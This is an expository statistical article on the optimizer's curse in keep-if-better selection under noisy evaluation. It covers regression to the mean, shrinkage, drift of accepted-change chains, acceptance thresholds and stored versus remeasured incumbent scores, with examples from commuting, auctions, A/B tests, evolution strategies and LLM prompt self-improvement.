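# The optimizer's curse in repeated keep-if-better comparisons under noisy evaluation

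## Keep-if-better rules and why the winner's score is too high

The optimizer's curse means that when scores contain error, the option with the highest score tends to be worse than its score. This happens even when the errors average zero across all the options, because choosing the highest score favors options whose errors raised their scores as well as options that are good.

Many systems improve themselves with a keep-if-better rule rather than by choosing the best from a list, which is the textbook setting. The system holds one current version, the incumbent. Someone proposes a variant, the candidate. An evaluator (a test set, an experiment, a panel of judges) scores both, and the candidate replaces the incumbent if and only if it scores higher. A commuter follows this rule when she tries a new route to work one morning and switches for good if the drive takes less time. Companies decide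 on website changes in much the same way. The language-model systems that Hu and Tang (2026) study in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* rewrite their own instructions and keep a rewrite when it does better on a small set of test questions.

The optimizer's curse affects the commuter because a noisy comparison decides which route to keep. This happens even though the commuter isn't maximising a fixed goal, which would take a set of options, a search for the best of them and a settled definition of "best". The commuter has no list of roads, isn't trying to find the fastest one in the city, and needs no objective beyond "better than now".

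The true value of a version is the quality that its score should measure, such as a road's average driving time over many ordinary mornings. The evaluation error is the score minus the true value. The measured gain is the candidate's score minus the incumbent's, the true gain is the same difference between true values, and the overstatement is the measured gain minus the true gain. Suppose the high street takes 30 minutes on average and the canal road takes 32. When the commuter times them, the high street takes 31 minutes and the canal road, with every light green, takes 27. In minutes saved, the measured gain is four, the true gain is minus two, and the overstatement is six, made up of five minutes of good luck on the canal road and one minute of bad luck on the high street. The overstatement always equals the candidate's error minus the incumbent's.

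We assume for now that the commuter times both roads again for each comparison, and that the errors are random and average zero for every road. Errors that are always in the same direction behave differently and involve Goodhart's law, which says that a measure tends to stop tracking quality once people select on it.

### From regression to the mean to the optimizer's curse

If something measures unusually high, a second measurement tends to be closer to the average, an effect called regression to the mean. Rasmusen (1992), in *Managerial Conservatism and Rational Information Acquisition*, explains it with a boss who must decide whether to replace the firm's current policy with a new one, based on a staff member's imperfect estimate. A new policy can look excellent because it is above average or because the estimate is too high, and a high estimate makes both more likely. So errors that average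 zero over all policies have a positive average among the policies that look good. If the staff member measured the same policy again, with a new and independent error, the second estimate would most likely be lower than the first. On average it would still be above the mean, because part of the first estimate's excess reflected the policy's true quality.

Capen, Clapp and Campbell, three engineers at the oil company Atlantic Richfield, described the effect in auctions for drilling rights in a 1971 paper, which Thaler (1988) credits with the first discussion of the winner's curse. A tract holds the same oil for whoever drills it, but each company bids on its own estimate, and companies with higher estimates tend to bid more. Hence, in the engineers' words, "the highest bidder tends to be one who has overvalued the prize". A company's estimates could be right on average over all the tracts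 it bid on and still be too high for the tracts it won. *On Competitive Bidding*, a mathematical treatment that quotes this passage, builds a model that supports the claim and extends it well beyond its original form. Thaler suggests demonstrating the effect by auctioning a jar of coins to a class. The average bid will very probably be less than the jar's value, and the winning bid will be more.

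Thaler also separates two ways a winner can suffer. The winner may lose money by paying more than the prize is worth, or may come out ahead but by less than estimated. The second can happen without an auction or rivals. Harrison and March, in a 1984 article on decision making, used the term postdecision surprise for the difference between what a chosen option turns out to be worth and what the decision maker expected. When people choose options for their high estimates, the surprise is unpleasant on average.

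Smith and Winkler (2006) named the effect in *The Optimizer's Curse* and worked out its size. Their simplest example, which Ben-Haim (2019) reproduces in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, has three options whose true values are all zero. Each option's score has a normally distributed error with mean zero and standard deviation 1, so about two thirds of the scores land between −1 and +1. The decision maker takes the option with the highest score. The expected score of that option is 0.85, although its true value is zero.

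The winner's score falls below zero only if all three errors are negative, which happens one time in eight. The other seven times, the winner looks better than it is. If F(v) is the probability that a single score lies below v, then F(v)³ is the probability that all three do. This makes F(v)³ the distribution of the highest score, and its mean is 3/(2√π), or about 0.85.

More options make it worse, though at a diminishing rate: the figure is 0.56 for two identical options, 1.03 for four and 1.54 for ten. Real differences between the options make it better. If the three true values are −1, 0 and +1, the expected disappointment drops to 0.54 and the decision maker finds the truly best option 73% of the time; with −2, 0 and +2 the figures are 0.21 and 92%. (These come from Smith and Winkler's correction (2007). A fault in their simulation had made the disappointment in the original paper much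 too small, 0.22 instead of 0.54 in the first of these cases.)

Shared errors also reduce the bias. Suppose two equally good options each have an even chance of scoring too high or too low by some fixed amount. If the errors are independent, at least one score is too high 75% of the time, so the winner's score is too high on average. If the errors are always the same, the winner's score is too high only as often as it is too low, and the bias vanishes. This is one reason to score incumbent and candidate on the same questions, or to time two roads in the same week.

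The general theorem holds whenever scores are unbiased, even if their errors are not normal or independent. Ben-Haim gives a short proof that compares the winner (the option with the highest score) with the best option (the one with the highest true value). The winner's score is at least as high as the best option's, and its true value is no higher, so its error (score minus true value) is at least as large. Because scores are unbiased and true values alone determine which option is best, the best option's error averages zero. The winner's error therefore averages zero or more.

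Three unbiased scores can produce a biased winning score because "unbiased" describes an option named in advance, whose errors would average out if it were scored over and over. The winner can't be named in advance, because the errors help determine which option wins. Smith and Winkler call this a matter of "proper conditioning", in a passage that a commenter quotes beneath Muehlhauser's post *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*. The scores are unbiased given the true values, but the decision maker has to choose knowing only the scores. Van Zwet and Cator (2020), in *The Significance Filter, the Winner's Curse and the Need to Shrink*, make the same point about researchers who attend only to statistically significant results. Estimates that are unbiased before anyone has seen the data need not be unbiased once people select among them.

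### A single candidate is enough

The examples so far have involved picking a maximum, but a commuter with only one canal road to try can also overestimate it. Marks (2013) analyzes this kind of error in *The Satisficer's Curse*. To satisfice is to accept an option because it is good enough, without trying to find the best. The satisficer's curse is the systematic overvaluation that results when someone chooses an uncertain prospect because its estimate exceeds a positive threshold. Marks considers it the most general of the three curses. A keep-if-better rule fits this description, with the incumbent's score as the threshold.

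Let one noise unit be the standard deviation of the error in the measured gain. (This error combines the errors in the candidate's and the incumbent's scores, so if those are independent and equally large, a noise unit is about 1.4 times either one.) Suppose a candidate's true gain is −1 noise unit. Its measured gain is unbiased before selection, because the error averages zero over many comparisons. The candidate passes only when the error is above +1, which happens in about 16% of comparisons. Hu and Tang calculate the average error in those comparisons as φ(1)/(1 − Φ(1)), or about 1.53 noise units, where φ(1) is the height of the standard normal curve at 1 and Φ(1) is the area under it to the left of 1. The accepted candidate therefore has an average measured gain of 0.53, although its true gain is −1. In the other 84% of comparisons the error averages −0.29, which brings the overall average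 back to zero, but those comparisons end in rejection and are left out of the list of improvements.

The same calculation works for any true gain. All the figures below are in noise units except the chance of acceptance.

| True gain | Chance of acceptance | Average error once accepted | Average measured gain once accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 2% | 2.37 | 0.37 |
| −1 | 16% | 1.53 | 0.53 |
| 0 | 50% | 0.80 | 0.80 |
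| +1 | 84% | 0.29 | 1.29 |
| +2 | 98% | 0.06 | 2.06 |

The overstatement is largest for candidates that should have been rejected, and it nearly disappears for clear improvements, which pass with or without luck. It is hard to tell harmful changes from helpful ones using only the last column. Accepted harmful changes show an average gain of about half a noise unit, accepted useless ones show 0.80, and the scatter from one comparison to the next is easily larger than this difference. A system that accepts many changes adds an overstatement of this kind each time.

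Van Zwet and Cator prove a matching result for significance tests, where the relative exaggeration of an effect shrinks as the test's power (its chance of detecting the effect) grows. Mudd, Zaidi and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage*, describe the same pattern in A/B tests, the randomised comparisons that companies such as Meta, their employer, use to decide on product changes. The bias grows with the noise and the height of the threshold, and shrinks as the true effect grows. A higher threshold keeps out more bad candidates, but a given candidate needs more luck to clear it, so its score is more inflated when it does.

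### Reliability and shrinkage

How much of a measured gain should one believe? That depends on how much the candidates really differ. Suppose the true gains of the candidates that come along have mean μ and variance s², and the errors in their measured gains have variance e². The reliability of the comparison is the share of the variance in measured gains that comes from true differences:

h² = s² / (s² + e²)

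It runs from 0, where every difference is luck, to 1, where there is no noise. If true gains and errors are independent and both follow normal distributions, Bayes' rule (the formula for revising a prior expectation in the light of evidence) turns a measured gain m into an expected true gain:

expected true gain = μ + h² × (m − μ)

Statisticians call this shrinkage because it pulls the measured gain towards the prior mean μ. A reliability of 1 leaves the measured gain unchanged, and a reliability of 0 replaces it with μ.

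Suppose the commuter's untried roads are on average 3 minutes slower than the present one, with a standard deviation of 3 minutes, and traffic adds an error with a standard deviation of 6 minutes to the measured gain. The reliability is then 9/(9 + 36), or 0.2. A new road that saves 7 minutes on its trial has done 10 minutes better than the average untried road, but only a fifth of that difference, 2 minutes, is expected to be real. The expected true gain is −3 + 2 = −1, so a commuter who switches should expect to lose a minute every morning. By the general threshold that Hu and Tang give for independent errors, −μe²/s², the commuter should switch only if the trial saves more than 12 minutes.

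Reliability also determines the size of the optimizer's curse when candidates differ at random. For the best of K candidates with independent errors, Hu and Tang's formula for the expected overstatement reduces to (1 − h²)σκ, where h² is the reliability, σ is the standard deviation of the measured gains, and κ is the expected maximum of K standard normal draws. Smith and Winkler's three identical options have h² = 0 and σ = 1, so the expected overstatement equals κ for three draws, which is their 0.85. With a reliability of one half, half of the winner's lead over the average candidate would be real.

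There is a dispute, or at least a difference of emphasis, about how much harm any of this does. Gelman (2026), in a blog post titled *The optimizer's curse*, insists that the curse does not lie in bad decisions: the decision maker may well have chosen as well as the information allowed, and only the forecast is too rosy. *Valuing Winners* (2026) likewise keeps the error in the selected option's own estimate apart from regret, which concerns whether the decision maker found the best option. For a list of options with equal noise and a common prior, Gelman is right. Shrinkage lowers the top score and leaves the ranking alone. (With unequal noise the ranking can change too, since a wildly uncertain front-runner may drop behind an option that someone has measured well.)

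Overestimates lead to wrong decisions more easily under a keep-if-better rule, because one option is always to keep the incumbent. Shrinkage can turn a candidate's gain from positive to negative, as it did for the road that saved seven minutes, and in that case the overestimate causes the rule to accept a candidate it should reject. Hu and Tang show that, with independent errors, accepting every positive measured gain is the best policy for a single step only if μ is zero, meaning the average proposal is exactly as good as the incumbent.

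Rasmusen had derived the same rule for managers decades before. In one of his examples, the status quo is worth exactly 100, and new policies are worth 90 on average with a standard deviation of 15. If the staff's estimates also have an error of 15, the boss should adopt a new policy only if it scores at least 110. With an error of 40, the threshold rises to 171. If new policies are worth 100 on average, the threshold stays at 100 however bad the estimates are. If they are worth 110 on average, an error of 15 puts the threshold at 90, below the status quo. Rasmusen expects the average proposal to be worse than the status quo because the status quo has usually been through some earlier selection, so a random alternative has to beat something already above average. Even if the boss sets the threshold correctly, adopted policies will fall short of their estimates on average, though adopting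 them may still have been right.

Rasmusen adds that this caution would be unjustified if the boss knew the status quo no better than the new policy. That seems right when the two estimates are the only evidence. But an incumbent's wins in earlier comparisons are further evidence about it, and a noisy score in the latest comparison doesn't cancel that evidence.

The correction depends on μ and s², and neither can be determined from a single comparison. Ben-Haim describes the Bayesian remedy but asks where the probability distributions would come from, and a reader of Muehlhauser's post has the same worry about which prior to use. Choosing a prior is hard for a one-off decision. It is easier for a system that has already tried many candidates, because its operators can estimate the prior from past comparisons, as Mudd and colleagues do with earlier experiments.

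Their simulations also illustrate the harm a wrong prior can do. When the true effects followed the normal distribution that the correction assumed, the shrunken estimates for experiments that passed the threshold showed no bias, whatever the threshold. When the true effects had heavy tails, meaning that a few were very large, applying the same shrinkage to every experiment could do worse than no correction at all, because it discounted real breakthroughs as though they were luck. Mudd and colleagues propose a method in which the shrinkage fades as the measured effect becomes extreme.

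Even a correct prior is not always enough. Mudd and colleagues point out that if a team tests the same change several times and estimates its effect only from the tests it passed, the analysis must also model that selection explicitly. A commuter who keeps trying the canal road until one morning goes well, and remembers only that morning, has the same problem.

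## Many accepted changes when every comparison is measured afresh

When a commuter keeps trying new roads, each road she accepts becomes the incumbent that the next one has to beat. She accepts a road only if it measures faster than the incumbent, so every accepted change has a measured gain. The list of accepted changes can therefore look much the same whether her drive is actually getting shorter or longer.

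### Drift per proposal

In the simplest model of a chain, the true gains of the proposals follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation s. Every comparison is fresh, meaning that both the incumbent and the candidate are measured anew. The measured gain is the true gain plus an independent normal error with mean zero and standard deviation e. The candidate replaces the incumbent if its measured gain is positive. For now, μ, s and e do not depend on how good the incumbent is.

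Lengler and Ravi's *Runtime Analysis of the (μ + 1)-ES in a Homogenous Progress Model* (2026) uses the same normal distributions for true gains and noise. They credit the idea to Esteban Real, who suggested it from experience with machine-learning tasks such as tuning the settings of a training run. Real made μ negative because a random change to something that already works usually makes it worse. The fixed distribution is meant for a search that is still far from the best possible version and improves slowly but steadily.

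In some problems the normal distribution follows from the geometry. Arnold and Beyer (2001), in *Local Performance of the (1 + 1)-ES in a Noisy Environment*, study a search that takes random steps to find the lowest point of a bowl in a space with very many dimensions. Almost every direction in such a space runs sideways along the wall of the bowl, and a straight step sideways ends slightly higher up. Arnold and Beyer show that the true gain of a random step is then normally distributed, with a mean of −s²/2 in suitable units. Larger steps have more variable gains and are worse on average.

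Drift is the expected change in the incumbent's true value per proposal, counting a rejection as zero. By the shrinkage formula, a proposal with measured gain m has an expected true gain of μ + h²(m − μ), where h² is the reliability, s²/(s² + e²). Let σ be the standard deviation of the measured gains, so that σ² = s² + e². With Φ and φ as before, a proposal passes with probability Φ(μ/σ), and the average of m − μ, counting zero for every rejected proposal, is σφ(μ/σ). Since h²σ equals s²/σ, the two parts combine to give

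drift = μ Φ(μ/σ) + (s²/σ) φ(μ/σ)

The first term is what the chain would gain or lose if it accepted the same share of proposals at random. The second is the added gain from accepting better proposals more often than worse ones. Noise shrinks the second term. If μ is negative, noise also raises the acceptance rate towards one half, which makes the first term more negative.

The same calculation without the shrinkage gives an average measured gain per proposal of μΦ(μ/σ) + σφ(μ/σ). This exceeds the drift by (e²/σ)φ(μ/σ), which is the overstatement per proposal.

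### When a chain of apparent gains goes down

If proposals are neutral on average (μ = 0), the first term vanishes and the drift is about 0.4s²/σ, which noise can reduce but not make negative. With s equal to one point, a chain rises by about 40 points per 100 proposals without noise, 13 with e = 3, and 4 with e = 10.

The results differ when proposals are harmful on average. The following figures are averages for 100 proposals with μ = −0.5 and s = 1, so about 31% are real improvements.

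| Noise e | Changes accepted | Sum of measured gains | True change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31 | +20 | +20 |
| 1 | 36 | +35 | +8 |
| 2 | 41 | +66 | −3 |
| 3 | 44 | +103 | −9 |
| 10 | 48 | +376 | −20 |

With e = 3, the chain accepts 44 changes whose measured gains add up to 103 points, but its true score ends about 9 points below where it started. The total measured gain is largest when the evaluator is noisiest. The true change varies between such chains with a standard deviation of about 6.5 points, so roughly 7% of them would end higher than they began.

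The drift is negative when

h² < a(1 − Φ(a))/φ(a), where a = −μ/σ

Here a is how far the average proposal lies below the incumbent, in standard deviations of the measured gain. The right-hand side is the reliability at which the chain breaks even. This break-even reliability is 0.12 for a = 0.1, 0.44 for a = 0.5 and 0.66 for a = 1. In the example with e = 3, a is 0.16 and the break-even reliability is about 0.18, but the actual reliability is only 0.10. The chain would break even at a noise of about 1.66. As noise grows, a shrinks and the break-even reliability falls, but the actual reliability falls faster. A chain whose proposals are even slightly harmful on average will therefore decline if the noise is large enough.

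Arnold and Beyer get the same drift formula for their bowl when the search remeasures the incumbent at every step. Once the noise in a score exceeds about 1.0 in their units, the expected gain is negative for a wide range of step sizes, and above about 1.4 it is negative for all but very large steps. The example with e = 3 corresponds to a step size of 1 and a noise of about 2.1, well within the range where the expected gain is negative. At extreme noise the search becomes a random walk that accepts half of all changes regardless of their quality, and the drift approaches μ/2.

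Hu and Tang analyze the case where every proposal is equally harmful (s = 0 and μ negative). Every accepted change then lowers the true value by |μ| despite showing a positive measured gain. Testing more candidates per round makes the true value fall faster. With μ = −0.5 and e = 3, a chain that tests one candidate per round accepts a change in 43% of rounds. If it tests four with independent errors and keeps the highest-scoring one if it beats the incumbent, it accepts a change in 90% of rounds.

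Varied proposals are easier to select from. Suppose bolder proposals are twice as harmful on average but also vary twice as much (μ = −1 and s = 2). With e still at 3, the chain gains about 3.5 points per 100 proposals instead of losing 9, because the good proposals stand out more from the noise.

### A sum of errors and a maximum of errors

The overstatement gets so large because it accumulates over the accepted changes. If a team instead drew up 100 variants of the first version, measured each once against it and took the one with the highest measured gain, it would make only one choice. With μ = −0.5, s = 1 and e = 3, the chosen variant's measured gain would exceed its true gain by about 7 points on average, compared with a total overstatement of 112 for a chain of 100 proposals. With 1,000 proposals, the single choice overstates by about 9 points and the chain by about 1,120.

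A single choice includes only the winner's error. Testing ten times as many variants raises the expected size of that error only slowly, because extremely lucky errors are rare. For large N, the expected maximum of N standard normal draws grows roughly as √(2 ln N). (The approximation is crude for short lists. Hu and Tang note that for four draws it gives 1.67, whereas the exact value is 1.03.) In the chain, each acceptance adds its own favorable error, about 2.6 points on average in this example. Remeasuring the incumbent removes its past luck from the next comparison but not from the total gain already recorded, so the summed overstatement grows in proportion to the number of acceptances. This result does not carry over to an incumbent that keeps its old score.

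Real gains add up in the same way, so building on earlier results helps only if enough of those results are real. With no noise, the chain of 100 proposals rises by 20 points, while the best of 100 variants of the first version gains only 2. With e = 3, the chain loses 9 points, while choosing once among the 100 variants gives a true gain of 0.3 points on average.

The bias can be corrected one accepted change at a time. *SAGE* (2026), which presents a method that uses agents to search for better prompts, describes the +29.4% obtained by chaining its measured gains as optimistically biased and applies the normal shrinkage formula to each promoted change. In the example above, the average accepted change has a measured gain of 2.35. Shrinkage turns this into −0.5 + 0.1 × 2.85, or about −0.215, and 44 such changes add up to about −9, which is the right answer. This works only if μ is the mean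 over all proposals, including the rejected ones. A cruder check, which needs no prior, is to measure the first and last versions once more, side by side. Neither new score was used to decide what to keep, so their difference is unbiased, though its error has a standard deviation of 3.

### The threshold that maximizes the expected gain of one step

Instead of correcting the total afterwards, one can demand more of each candidate. Setting the shrinkage formula to zero and solving for m gives the threshold behind the commuter's 12 minutes:

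τ* = −μe²/s²

With μ = −0.5, s = 1 and e = 3, the acceptance threshold is 4.5 points. The chain then accepts about 6 of 100 proposals instead of 44, and its total true change is about +0.8 points instead of −9.

The threshold helps mostly by avoiding the loss. Very little can be gained at this noise level, as the same 100 proposals would yield 20 points with perfect measurement. The threshold also doesn't make the recorded gains accurate. The 6 accepted changes show measured gains of about 33 points in total, and each overstates its true gain by 5.7 points, more than twice as much as under the keep-if-better rule.

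Researchers in several fields have arrived at this threshold. Sudijono, Ejdemyr and colleagues (2024), in *Optimizing Returns from Experimentation Programs*, derive it for A/B tests at Netflix, where the aim is to maximize the total return from a stream of ideas. They also give the expected gain per test under the rule, which is 0.008 points for the numbers above, and show that at a fixed mean this gain rises as the true effects become more varied. Arnold and Beyer instead ask how far a search should deliberately overrate its incumbent. In their units, the best amount is the square of the noise in a score, which equals τ* for the bowl.

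In *Thresholding*, Markon, Arnold and colleagues (2001) worked on a simplified elevator control problem in which every evaluation was noisy. They proposed accepting a new solution only if it appeared better than the incumbent by at least a margin τ. Bartz-Beielstein (2005), in *New Experimentalism Applied to Evolutionary Computation*, explains that a margin can help because a search that selects only candidates that look better can still go astray when good candidates are rare and scores are noisy.

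Hu and Tang stress that the rule optimizes only one step ahead. In the model this does no harm, because accepting a change doesn't affect the prospects of later proposals, so the best rule for each step is also the best for the sum. It matters when a change does affect later proposals, since a modest gain may make better ones possible or use up the last easy improvement.

The more serious difficulty is that setting the threshold requires knowing μ, s and e. Bartz-Beielstein makes this objection to earlier theoretical work on thresholds, whose formulas used quantities that are seldom known in a real search, such as the distance to the optimum or the chance of producing a better candidate. *A Decision Theoretic Approach to A/B Testing* (2017) and Sudijono and colleagues both take the missing values from past tests, but a chain that has just begun has no past tests.

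A threshold based on wrong values can give up much of the possible gain or even produce a loss. Suppose a team uses the threshold of 4.5 but its proposals are neutral on average, so the right threshold is zero. It gains about 4.6 points per 100 proposals instead of 12.6. If μ is −0.5 as assumed but s is 0.5 instead of 1, the right threshold is 18, because s enters the formula squared, and a chain that uses 4.5 loses about 1.7 points per 100 proposals. An error in s is easy to miss, since with e = 3 nearly all of the variation in measured gains is noise in either case.

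### Why progress stops at a plateau

So far we have held μ fixed as the incumbent changes, but μ eventually falls because good proposals become rarer as the chain uses up the easy improvements. For this reason, Sudijono and colleagues assume a mean effect of zero or less, which they consider realistic for many mature experimentation programs.

The chain stops rising where the drift reaches zero. With s = 1, this happens when μ has fallen to about −0.27 if e = 3, and to about −0.87 if e = 1. Suppose μ starts at zero and falls by 0.01 for each point the incumbent gains. The chain then levels off about 27 points above its start if e = 3, and about 87 points above if e = 1. Going from e = 3 to e = 1 by averaging independent measurements takes nine times as many measurements per comparison, which the team has to weigh against a plateau about three times as high.

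At the lower plateau, 39% of proposals are still real improvements, so a team can stall there while it still has good ideas. The team accepts about 47% of all proposals, and the harmful changes it accepts cancel out the helpful ones. The measured gains add up to about 113 points for every 100 proposals, even though the true gain averages zero.

Incumbents that start above the plateau also decline toward it. Suppose experts hand-build a first version that is 50 points up on the same scale, where μ is −0.5. With e = 3, the chain makes it worse, quickly at first and then more slowly as it approaches 27. A noisy chain can therefore do more damage to a very good starting version than to a mediocre one.

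Without noise there is no such level. Lengler and Ravi prove that the noise-free chain grows by exactly φ(δ) − δ(1 − Φ(δ)) per proposal, where δ = −μ and s = 1. That is 8.3 points per 100 proposals at δ = 1, 0.85 at δ = 2 and 0.04 at δ = 3. Growth nearly stops as δ rises because good proposals become rare, but the chain never declines.

Even a little noise can hinder a keep-if-better search that remeasures its incumbent at every comparison. *Evolutionary Algorithms Are Significantly More Robust to Noise When They Ignore It* (2024) compares such a search with one that does not remeasure, using 128 runs per setting on LeadingOnes, a standard test problem that scores a string of ones and zeros by counting the ones before the first zero. As the incumbent's run of leading ones grows, a random change is more likely to break it, so proposals get worse as the incumbent improves. At one of the noise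 levels, the evaluator misreads an average of one bit in every n evaluations of a string of length n. At this level, the search that remeasures begins to have trouble finding the optimum when the strings are 128 bits long.

A threshold moves the plateau to a lower μ. Under the one-step rule the expected gain of a step is never negative, so the chain doesn't decline on average, but its gains eventually become too small to matter. Hu and Tang estimate that over T proposals, tested one at a time, progress is negligible once −μσ/s² exceeds √(2 ln T). For e = 3, s = 1 and 100 proposals, this happens when μ reaches about −0.96, compared with −0.27 for the keep-if-better rule. With 10,000 proposals it happens at about −1.36, so making 100 times as many proposals helps only a little. The estimate is a heuristic, not a limit on what a chain can reach. The threshold also has to rise as μ falls. Bartz-Beielstein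 draws the same conclusion from the earlier work, in which the best margin grows as the search approaches the optimum and becomes infinite at the optimum, where any further change can only do harm.

### What depends on the normal distribution

The drift formula, the break-even reliability, the threshold −μe²/s² and the exact values of μ at the plateau all depend on the assumed distributions, but the main conclusions about direction do not. For a single proposal with a fixed true gain and an independent error, scaling up the error makes a helpful proposal pass less often and a harmful one more often, whatever the shape of the error distribution. Both changes lower the expected true gain, so more noise never raises the drift of a keep-if-better rule.

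As the noise grows without limit, acceptance becomes unrelated to quality, and the drift approaches μ times the share of errors that are positive. If μ is zero, this limit is zero, so noise alone cannot cause a decline. If μ is negative and some errors are positive, the limit is negative, so enough noise always causes a decline.

The average true gain of the accepted changes responds less predictably to noise than the drift does. *Decision Noise in Threshold Selection* (2026) proves that if the share of accepted candidates is fixed, more noise makes the accepted group worse for any distribution. A keep-if-better rule fixes the threshold instead, so noise can raise the average gain of the accepted group even as it lowers the total gain. This happens when most proposals are good, because noise then causes more slightly helpful proposals to be rejected than slightly harmful ones to be accepted.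 With independent normal distributions, this requires more than about 80% of candidates to pass in the absence of noise. When proposals are harmful on average, fewer than half would pass without noise, and noise lowers both the average and the total.

Sudijono and colleagues prove that if the errors are normal, the best one-step rule for any distribution of true effects is to accept every change whose measured gain exceeds some threshold. The formula for that threshold requires much stronger assumptions. The best threshold depends on the shape of the distribution, and s can be a poor summary of it. A few disastrous proposals make s² much larger without making the ordinary ones any easier to tell apart. Hu and Tang found that the normal formula overstated the reliability of their comparisons where the true effects had heavy tails of this kind. A threshold calculated from such an s would be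 too low.

How fast the best-of-N overstatement grows also depends on the tails of the error distribution. With normal errors, it grows as √(2 ln N). If very large errors are more common than under a normal distribution, it can grow much faster, and if errors have a fixed upper limit, it levels off. In all these cases, the chain's summed overstatement grows in proportion to the number of acceptances, as long as the distributions of proposals and errors stay the same.

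## When the current version keeps its old score

Remeasuring the incumbent for every comparison takes two measurements per candidate, so many systems measure each version once and compare later candidates with the stored score. For example, a commuter remembers that the canal road once took 27 minutes and switches only if another road takes less, but the canal road averages 32 minutes. Its stored score is five minutes too good. This gap between the incumbent's stored score and its true value is called its overvaluation.

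When the current version keeps its old score, any lucky error in that score remains, and every later candidate has to beat the inflated score. If the current version is instead re-evaluated for each comparison, a lucky error helps it only once, because the next comparison draws a new error.

### A hundred equally good versions

Suppose all versions are equally good, so every measured gain is luck. Let one score unit be the standard deviation of the error in a single score. (The noise unit used earlier is about 1.4 score units.) The process starts with one version and tests 100 candidates.

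When the current version keeps its old score, a candidate replaces it only if the candidate's score is the highest so far. The kth score is the highest of the first k with probability 1/k, so the expected number of replacements is 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/101, or about 4. The version kept at the end has the highest of the 101 scores, which is on average 2.5 score units above that version's true value.

When the current version is scored again for each comparison, every candidate has an even chance of winning, so about 50 replace it. The average winning margin is 1.13 score units, so the reported gains add up to about 56.

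| Candidates | Replacements, stored scores | Sum of gains, stored scores | Replacements, fresh comparisons | Sum of gains, fresh comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4 | 2.5 | 50 | 56 |
| 1,000 | 6 | 3.2 | 500 | 564 |

Stored gains add up to so little because each one starts where the last one ended. Steps from 0 to 1.1, from 1.1 to 1.9 and from 1.9 to 2.5 total only 2.5. With fresh comparisons, the winner usually scores lower the next time, so the next candidate's gain can cover some of the same range again. The total overstatement therefore grows like a sum of errors when scores are fresh, but like a maximum of errors when they are stored.

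Replacements also become rarer in the stored chain. After 101 scores, there is an even chance that the next 101 will bring no replacement. Although all the versions are equally good, the log looks as if a team found some improvements early and then reached the limit of what was possible.

An overvalued incumbent also makes it harder for real improvements to pass. If its stored score is 2.5 units too high, a candidate that is truly one unit better passes only 7% of the time, compared with 76% in a fresh comparison. A candidate that is one unit worse passes about 0.02% of the time, compared with 24%. Keeping the old score therefore rejects more of both the better and the worse candidates, and which effect matters more depends on the proposals.

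### Luck against real gains

Arnold and Beyer worked out this trade-off for an evolution strategy, a search method that varies its current solution at random and selects by score. Theirs has one parent and one offspring, so it follows a keep-if-better rule. The incumbent is a point in n-dimensional space, and a candidate is made by adding a normally distributed random number with standard deviation σ to each of its coordinates. The function to minimize is the squared distance from an unknown lowest point, which is the bowl of the previous section.

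The normalized step size is σn/R and the normalized noise is νn/(2R²), where R is the distance to the lowest point and ν is the standard deviation of the error in a score. Arnold and Beyer hold both normalized quantities constant and let n go to infinity. This assumes that ν shrinks as the search approaches the lowest point. If ν were constant instead, the normalized noise would quadruple each time the distance halved.

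When candidates differ in quality, the overvaluation need not keep growing. Suppose the incumbent is worth 10 but has a stored score of 15. If a candidate worth 14 scores 16, it wins, and the overvaluation falls from 5 to 2. A candidate worth 10 that scores 16 would also win, but would raise the overvaluation to 6. Lucky errors raise the overvaluation and real gains lower it, until the two effects balance and its distribution stops changing. If the step size is zero, there are no real gains, and the overvaluation is the maximum of all the errors so far, as with the equally good versions above.

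Arnold and Beyer find that without remeasuring, the expected true gain at this balance is never negative, whatever the step size. With remeasuring, as described earlier, it is negative over a wide range of step sizes once the normalized noise exceeds about 1.0. The difference arises because a stored score never falls without remeasuring. Once the average overvaluation is constant, the true value must on average rise as fast as the stored score, so it can't be falling. The stored score is still too high, but its average rate of increase matches the true rate of progress.

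The true value can fall only a little before the balance is reached. Any loss widens the gap between the stored score and the true value, which can't exceed the luckiest error drawn so far. If the errors are independent and equally noisy, the expected loss over 100 proposals is at most 2.5 score units. This holds for any mixture of good and bad proposals, even if the proposals get worse as the current version improves. When each comparison uses fresh scores, the loss has no such limit.

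The example from the previous section (μ = −0.5, s = 1 and e = 3) shows how much this can matter. The last row below is a rough estimate.

| Rule, for 100 proposals | Measurements | Changes accepted | Recorded gain | True change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh comparisons, keep if better | 200 | 44 | +103 | −9 |
| Fresh comparisons, threshold of 4.5 | 200 | 6 | +33 | +0.8 |
| Stored scores, keep if better | 101 | 5 | +6 | +1 |

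The chain with stored scores does about as well as the one with the calculated threshold, but it takes half as many measurements and doesn't require knowing μ, s or e.

### An accidental threshold, usually too high

A stored score works as a threshold because a candidate's measured score has to exceed the incumbent's true score by more than the incumbent's overvaluation. This rejects small measured gains, which are mostly noise, but it also rejects small real gains, so a larger overvaluation is not always better. The best average overvaluation equals the one-step threshold from the previous section, which is 4.5 points in the example.

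Arnold and Beyer show that the overvaluation, which nobody sets directly, ends up above this level for any finite step size. An incumbent with a very lucky error stays much longer than one with a modest error, so at a random moment the incumbent is likely to have a very lucky error. In the example, their equation gives a final average overvaluation of about 11 points, where only about one proposal in 10,000 succeeds. Errors of 11 points are so rare that the chain would need millions of proposals to reach that average. With larger steps, the chain reaches its balance sooner, and much of the overvaluation builds up within the first few proposals.

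When the current version keeps its old score, the search stagnates because more noise lowers the acceptance rate, which approaches zero for very small steps. If both versions are measured afresh for each comparison, more noise instead moves the rate closer to one half. Arnold and Beyer still find that at the best step size, the search without remeasuring is never worse than the search with it, and is clearly better when noise is high. They suggest remeasuring the current version occasionally, which would reduce the overvaluation without removing it at every step.

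Measuring each candidate several times and averaging the results also reduces the noise. Arnold and Beyer calculate when the extra measurements are worthwhile, assuming the search always uses the best step size. A single measurement is most efficient up to a normalized noise of 1.44, two are best up to 1.90, and ten become worthwhile only above 3.75. So a team with a fixed number of measurements is often better off trying more candidates than measuring each one more times.

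Overvaluation causes more trouble when a system uses its acceptance rate to adjust its search. Many evolution strategies follow a rule that Ingo Rechenberg proposed for searches without noise. They take larger steps if more than a fifth of recent candidates succeeded and smaller steps if fewer did. Without noise, this makes sense because a small step in a smooth landscape succeeds almost half the time, so a low success rate means the steps are too large.

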